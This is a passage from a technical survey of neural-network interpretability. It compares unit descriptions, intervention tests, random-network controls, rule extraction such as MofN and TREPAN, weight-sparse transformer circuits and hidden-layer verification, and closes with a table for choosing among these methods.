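A description can correctly predict how a unit responds to new inputs and still be wrong if those inputs come from the same source as the old ones. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this while trying to interpret units in the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated one unit in each of several collections of text.

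| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | A character takes out an object |

Each pattern looks convincing on its own, and someone who saw only the Quora questions might confidently call this a unit for song titles. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across four datasets, so this unit was not unusual.

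They also compared units with random directions, and mixed in random sets of sentences without telling the people looking for patterns that they had done so. Two people both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for units, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the random sets. A shared theme among top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a unit is special, as Szegedy and colleagues had argued for images.

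Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction differ from one dataset to the next. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the top ten often come from the same neighbourhood and share a theme even if the direction is unrelated to that theme. People also differ in how readily they see patterns, with one annotator finding 0.56 per set of sentences on average and another finding 1.6.

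In any one dataset, between 23% and 30% of unit-token pairs showed a steady trend, with the token becoming more or less common as the unit's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets, but that is far more than chance would produce. The trends found in all four are the most likely to hold for text in general.

Using a mixed dataset reduces the risk of this illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws its examples from the Pile, a large collection of smaller datasets, and reports that each unit's top examples came from at least two of them. It also focuses on units that help predict a particular next token, whose behaviour may vary less with context. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a unit activates most strongly in only one kind of text.

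### Intervening on the unit

A unit can reliably indicate a property that the rest of the network does not use. To find out whether the network uses the unit, researchers have to change its activation and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Mu and Andreas edited the input instead, which changes many units at once.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on simple tasks it already solved, such as naming the year after a given one. Their tests included one for a unit that supposedly represents years.

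1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the unit's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the unit's activation with the recorded one.
3. If this unit carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

They did the same for numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time. They ranked units by how well GPT-4's description linked them to the concept, then replaced the activations of larger and larger groups from the top of the ranking. On every task except numbers, this changed the answer about as often as replacing random units. Replacing units chosen by measuring which ones were active on the relevant words had a much stronger effect, so the network contained suitable units that the descriptions had failed to identify.

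Huang and colleagues found that no single unit could change the answer in the expected way on any task they tried. In the first layer, the best-matched 20% of units accounted for 80% of the effect, but that 20% was still hundreds of units. They conclude that individual units are not the best level for causal explanation.

However, an intervention on a unit can leave the output unchanged even when the unit's description is exactly right. The second small network in the first section has one hidden unit for each pair of inputs and outputs "yes" when any of these units is on. If only input 3 is on, turning on the unit for inputs 1 and 2 changes the output from "no" to "yes". If inputs 1 and 3 are on, the same intervention changes nothing, because the unit for that pair already makes the output "yes". A test therefore has to use inputs on which the unit could change the output, and it may have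 to change several units together when they carry the same information.

The descriptions in the GPT-2 XL study also didn't cover what a unit does to the output. OpenAI points out that a unit active on full stops could signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or could help count sentences. Units with these two roles would have the same description, but changing them would have different effects. A full explanation needs to state both what activates the unit and what the unit causes.

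Oikarinen and Weng used a gentler intervention to test how much of a unit's effect a description captures. They replaced the unit's real activation with the one predicted from its description and measured how much the network's error on each image changed. A score of 1 means the replacement made no difference, and 0 means it was no better than always using the unit's average activation. In the last block of ResNet-50, their weighted sums scored 0.07 on average and earlier methods scored about 0.02 or less, so these descriptions capture very little of what the units contribute to the network's answers.

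### Repeating the method on a random network

A method may produce convincing explanations even when the network has learned nothing. The control is to replace the trained weights with random ones and run the whole method again. If the new explanations look just as convincing, the original ones cannot be evidence of what the network learned in training.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt describe how this control exposed a problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a decision. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that many saliency methods gave nearly the same maps after all the network's parameters had been reset. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no information from the network. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked plausible whether or not they reflected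 the network's decision.

In 2025, Heap and colleagues applied the control to sparse autoencoders by training them on the activations of language models with random weights. An automated scoring method rated the resulting latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. One possible reason is that text has structure before any network processes it. A random network still gives each token its own pattern of activation, so an autoencoder can find a direction for the percent sign even though the network has learned nothing about percentages.

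The descriptions tested by this control may still be accurate. A latent in a random network may really respond to percent signs, just as a unit with randomly chosen weights may follow an exact M-of-N rule. But the control shows that a good description of a unit's inputs is not enough to prove that the network learned the concept or uses it. Showing that the network learned the concept requires a clear difference between the trained network and the random one, and showing that it uses the concept requires an intervention.

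### Why a finite test is incomplete

All these tests sample only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, whether the inputs are text or the small images from the first section. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens can form about 10⁴⁷ ten-token sequences.

Testing on random inputs can still show that a rule is rarely wrong. If a rule and a unit agree on all of 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of inputs from the same source. That would be excellent for most purposes, but if a unit is active on only 0.5% of inputs, disagreements on 0.03% could amount to 6% of its activations, enough to hide a second meaning. This bound also doesn't apply to inputs from a different source, and the descriptions of BERT's units failed on such inputs.

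A proof covering every input would settle whether an explanation is right, but checking even simple rules is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A program also can't prove an explanation that relies on a named concept, such as "active when the picture shows a dog", because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels count as a dog. OpenAI warns that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on unfamiliar text, because they describe a correlation but not the mechanism that produces it.

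## Where explanations by input combinations remain useful

Few descriptions of hidden units in large networks have passed the tests in the previous section. Rules over inputs have worked better in networks designed to be explainable, and for questions that don't require explaining every unit.

### Networks built from known rules

Towell and Shavlik tested their MofN method on two tasks from molecular biology. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit called nucleotides, written A, G, T and C. The first task was to decide whether a stretch of 57 nucleotides contains a promoter, a site where a protein binds and starts the expression of a gene. Existing rules from the biological literature required certain nucleotides in two binding regions, roughly 10 and 35 positions before the gene, and others elsewhere that give the DNA a suitable shape. These rules were so strict that none of the 53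 promoters in a set of 106 sequences satisfied them.

A program called KBANN converted the rules into a network, with a unit for each conclusion, such as "the minus-10 region is present". Extra links with small weights let training bring in nucleotides that the rules did not mention. Towell and Shavlik explain in their shorter paper that, before training, such a network gives exactly the same answers as the rules. Training then corrected the weights, and MofN turned the trained network back into rules.

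The second task was to find splice junctions, the points where cells cut superfluous DNA out of a gene. It used 1,000 examples and 21 textbook rules, which classified 61% of the examples correctly. The table compares the MofN rules with other methods on sequences not used in training.

| Compared with the MofN rules | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | no significant difference | no significant difference |
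| Subset, applied to the same network | less accurate | less accurate |
| C4.5, a decision-tree learner with no prior rules | less accurate | no significant difference |
| LINUS, which gives C4.5 the prior rules as extra inputs | less accurate | no significant difference |
| EITHER, which edits the prior rules directly | less accurate | not tested |

MofN's rules were also short enough to read, whereas Subset's promoter rules had 1,582 conditions in all. In one example, MofN replaced a network of about 3,000 links with nine rules. One of them identifies the minus-10 region when at least two of three particular nucleotides are present and none of three unfavourable matches is. But five of the nine were inequalities with numerical weights, and Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky".

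The extracted rules ignored the conditions about the DNA's shape. Another method, EITHER, also dropped them, which suggests that the omission reflects the data rather than one method's quirk. The extracted rules also allowed imperfect matches, whereas the old rules required every nucleotide to match. Towell and Shavlik think this partly explains the result on promoters, because a promoter works if enough chemical bonds form, and an M-of-N rule can express that condition directly.

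On the training examples, the extracted rules agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. When the network was wrong, they agreed with it only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. This disagreement is good for classifying DNA, since extraction seems to remove some of what the network had learned by accident, but it means the rules do a poor job of explaining the network's mistakes.

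Starting from known rules gave the hidden units names and the grouped weights that MofN needs. The rules also identified the important inputs and determined how many hidden units to use. Towell and Shavlik chose these two problems because they are among the few real ones with both labelled examples and roughly correct rules.

Bad starting rules can make a network learn worse than it would from random starting weights. Towell and Shavlik built networks from 15 altered versions of the rule for the "exactly two of six attributes" puzzle, and seven of them could not learn their training examples. An ordinary network with random starting weights reliably learned the whole puzzle from 47% of its cases.

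### Networks with few connections per unit

Training can also make units easier to explain by leaving each one with few inputs. An early example is the "connectionist scientist game" of McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky (1991), in which networks learn sets of logical rules in repeated rounds. Towell and Shavlik describe the method as similar to MofN, except that it assumes every link's weight is either zero or one large positive value. They expected this assumption to be too restrictive for many real problems.

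A weight of exactly zero removes an input from a unit's rule. Ordinary units are hard to describe because many weak inputs add up, and zero weights prevent this. They also leave fewer input combinations to search, as the table shows for on-off inputs.

| Inputs with nonzero weights | Input combinations | Candidates in the ordered M-of-N search | Literals in the longest M-of-N rule, as DNF |
|---|---|---|---|
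| 4 | 16 | 10 | 12 |
| 9 | 512 | 45 | 630 |
| 2,048 | 3.2 × 10⁶¹⁶ | 2,098,176 | 5.8 × 10⁶¹⁷ |

Explanations still grow quickly when chained across layers. If every unit has nine inputs and no two units share any, a third-layer unit depends on 729 network inputs. A readable explanation therefore also requires that most units play no part in a given task.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, alternates layers of ordinary units with attention layers, which move information between tokens. All the layers read from and add to a shared set of running totals called residual channels. Most of the study's models had eight layers and about 2,000 channels, and learned to predict the next token in Python code.

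The researchers began with a dense network, in which nearly all weights are nonzero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, usually allowing only one in four to be nonzero.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it to a fixed standard while every other unit was frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so those units were necessary for the task.

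The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (units or channels) and 9 connections.

1. One unit in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention layer uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.
4. The copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

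The first unit computes a plain "or". The units and channels in the middle of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think it might be possible to understand them without starting from a task.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and applies a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would raise the average. Both predictions held in the full model, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is the same kind of evidence as the edited pictures that tested concept formulas. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work.

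Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. When the total number of weights was fixed, setting more of them to zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

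To study existing dense models, researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and learned to translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel and translated the change to the dense model, it became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

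#### Do sparse units follow on-off rules?

A unit with few inputs may still have no short rule if its exact activation matters. Gao and colleagues tested whether it does by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values. The circuits often still worked, though the results were noisy. Some nodes have more than two meaningful values, such as one in the bracket circuit that distinguishes text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

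Among models of the same total size, those with more nonzero weights generally worked better with two-valued nodes, while those with fewer had smaller circuits. On-off rules need nodes that have few inputs and switch cleanly between two values, so the sparsest network may not be the easiest to describe with such rules. This is an inference, because the study did not extract M-of-N rules.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for simple conditions at the even finer level of single weights. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short condition describing those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

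To test the condition, they restored the weight only on text where the condition held. Doing so had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect on the model's error, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The condition also had to apply to no more than half of the text. The table shows how many nonzero weights reliably met these requirements on new text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable condition |
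|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code, from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of the rates in the results table. Even a rate of 15% leaves most nonzero weights unexplained, but the difference between sparse and dense models is large.

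One unit in the code model is active on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. These weights matter under different conditions, which distinguish numbers with one, two and three digits, among other cases. The label "detects digits" leaves out these distinctions. However, knowing when each weight matters does not explain what the unit computes from all nine inputs together.

#### When a small circuit is misleading

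A small circuit may not be the one the full network uses. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work of Gao and colleagues with three language tasks. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but on the third only some did, and the difference was smaller. Drori then tried a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for a real task of choosing "he" or "she".

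Some units also responded to different inputs after the rest of the network was pruned. One responded to men's names in the full model and to women's names in the pruned one. A rule taken from the pruned circuit would therefore misdescribe that unit in the full model.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by using the other person's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many pruned circuits seem to have done this. When both people had the same gender, these circuits failed almost completely, while the full model was right 81% of the time.

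Drori blames the pruning method and not sparse training. The replication also set removed units to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The evidence for the nesting circuit is stronger because predictions based on it held in the unpruned model.

Sparsity may also help less outside language models. *Sparse but not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) points out that a circuit's small size does not show that its units have clearer meanings, and examines whether they do in image transformers pruned after training.

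### Guarantees about hidden layers

Some uses need a reliable link between hidden units and an output, but don't require knowing what each unit means. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that finds such links in networks where information flows in one direction. The tool records a layer's activations on many inputs, then learns a decision tree that uses them to predict a property of the output, such as "the answer is 5". Each path through the tree gives a rule about hidden units, such as "if unit 2 is on and unit 0 is off, the answer is 1".

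The tool can then call a solver, a program that searches for a counterexample to the rule. If the solver shows that none exists, the rule is proved for a limited region, in which each input and each unit in the layer stays within the range seen on training examples that satisfy the rule. If the attempt fails, the tool narrows the activations, and then the inputs, to those of a single example. The last step always succeeds but covers only one input, so knowing that a rule was proved is of little use without knowing the size of the region.

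Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A rule for the digit 5 covered 78% of the test images of that digit with no false positives, and the solver proved the rule for the full region in 15 seconds. But the rule uses a ten-unit layer that appears to be the output layer, with one unit per digit. It requires unit 5 to be above 2,202.6 and every other unit except unit 9 to be below limits lower than that. The rule's own conditions therefore guarantee that unit 5 exceeds eight of the other nine units.

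A rule for the digit 2, based on the 32-unit layer below, was harder to prove. The solver ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the remaining three. The whole process took 20 minutes. The rule covered only 18% of the test images of a 2.

The method did not find a useful rule in CLIP, a large network that matches images with text. Gopinath and colleagues used 263,168 activations from one layer to predict whether CLIP would classify a picture of a car or truck correctly. On test images, they reported a precision of 67% and a recall of 69% for the rule that predicts a correct classification. These percentages imply that the rule held for 69 of the 100 images CLIP classified correctly and 34 of the 49 it classified incorrectly, which is about 69% of each group. They did not report a proof of the rule.

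Rules about a hidden layer can still help prove a property of a whole network. A proof that a condition on the inputs guarantees a safe output can be split into two shorter proofs, one that the condition guarantees a pattern in the hidden layer and one that the pattern guarantees a safe output. Gopinath and colleagues suggest this for ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions.

They also describe how to explain a hidden pattern by its inputs. Starting from one example, the tool removes input values one at a time as long as the solver can prove that the rest still force the pattern. The values that remain are a sufficient reason for several hidden units at once, and unlike rules learned from data, they come with a guarantee. However, the explanation applies to one example, and each step needs a proof that may take too long in a large network.

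### When only the outputs matter

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, the black-box method mentioned in the first section. Each test in TREPAN's decision tree can be an M-of-N rule over the inputs.

TREPAN first expands the leaf where it can correct the most disagreement with the network. It scores each leaf by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those inputs on which the tree and network disagree. A leaf reached by 20% of inputs with 10% disagreement scores 0.02, and one reached by 5% with 50% disagreement scores 0.025, so TREPAN expands the second.

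Ordinary tree learners run short of data deep in the tree because few training examples reach those nodes. TREPAN instead generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests leading to a node and runs the network on them. Craven and Shavlik used at least 1,000 examples to choose each test and allowed at most 15 tests per tree. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy, trained on the data | TREPAN fidelity |
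|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a larger, harder set) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were 1.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks but more accurate than C4.5 on every task, though not significantly so on promoters. They were also small. For protein-coding DNA, the average TREPAN tree had 10 tests with 36 conditions, while the C4.5 tree had 155 tests. Fidelity was weaker on promoters, where the tree and network disagreed on about one sequence in seven despite similar accuracy.

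In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), Frosst and Hinton recommended training a decision tree to imitate a deep network instead of trying to explain the network's decisions through individual hidden units. The effect of one hidden unit depends on what the other units in its layer are doing, so explaining it in isolation reveals little about a decision. They add that a deep network may rely on many weak regularities in its training data, and nothing in the network separates the real ones from accidents of the sample.

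Their tree is "soft" because each branching point gives a probability of going left or right. On handwritten digits, the original network was 99.21% accurate. The tree trained to imitate it was 96.76% accurate, making about four times as many errors, while a tree trained only on the correct labels was 94.45% accurate. Each branching point in the tree computes a weighted sum of all 784 pixels. A person can follow one path of eight such sums, but each sum has the same fan-in problem as a hidden unit.

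A tree also cannot show how the network reaches its answers, so it could not tell apart the two small networks in the first section. Methods that look inside the network can also fail to show this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests *cross-layer transcoders*, which are transcoders whose latents can contribute to several later layers, on a small logical network with a known structure. These transcoders can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of single-step ones, which gives the right behaviour but hides the real steps.

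Frosst and Hinton's argument is therefore strongest when people only need to predict or check a network's answers. It does not help someone who wants to repair a hidden unit or find out whether the network uses a particular intermediate step. Hidden layers can occasionally help even with predicting answers, as they did for ECLAIRE on the XOR task.

### Choosing a method

The table matches methods to situations. "Experiment" means researchers tested the method in roughly that setting, and "inference" means the recommendation follows from counts or from results elsewhere.

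| Fan-in | Depth | Inputs | Purpose | Method | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 20 | A single unit | On or off | Find an exact rule | Exhaustive search | Inference from the number of combinations |
| Hundreds, with weights in groups | A few layers | Named, with roughly correct rules | Improve the known rules | KBANN and MofN | Experiment: two DNA tasks |
| 128 or 256 | Final layer, trained on labels | Unnamed hidden units | Find which units decide a class | Ordered M-of-N search | Experiment: small image networks |
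| Ten | One hidden layer | Named columns of a table | Find units the network does not need | Separate rules for each layer, as in xDNN(ASP) | Experiment: artificial data. Inference for deeper networks |
| About ten or fewer nonzero weights | About eight layers | Tokens and partly nameable channels | Trace a simple behaviour | Sparse training, with circuits checked in the full model | Experiment for circuits traced by hand. Inference for M-of-N rules |
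| Any | Many layers | Pixels or tokens | Describe what a unit responds to | Concept formulas, tested on new and edited inputs | Experiment, usually with a weak fit |
| Any | Layers near the output | Any | Guarantee an output in a limited region | Prophecy | Experiment: one small digit network. Inference for larger ones |
| Any | Any | Named | Predict the network's answers | TREPAN or a similar tree | Experiment: four tasks with at most one hidden layer. Inference for deep networks |
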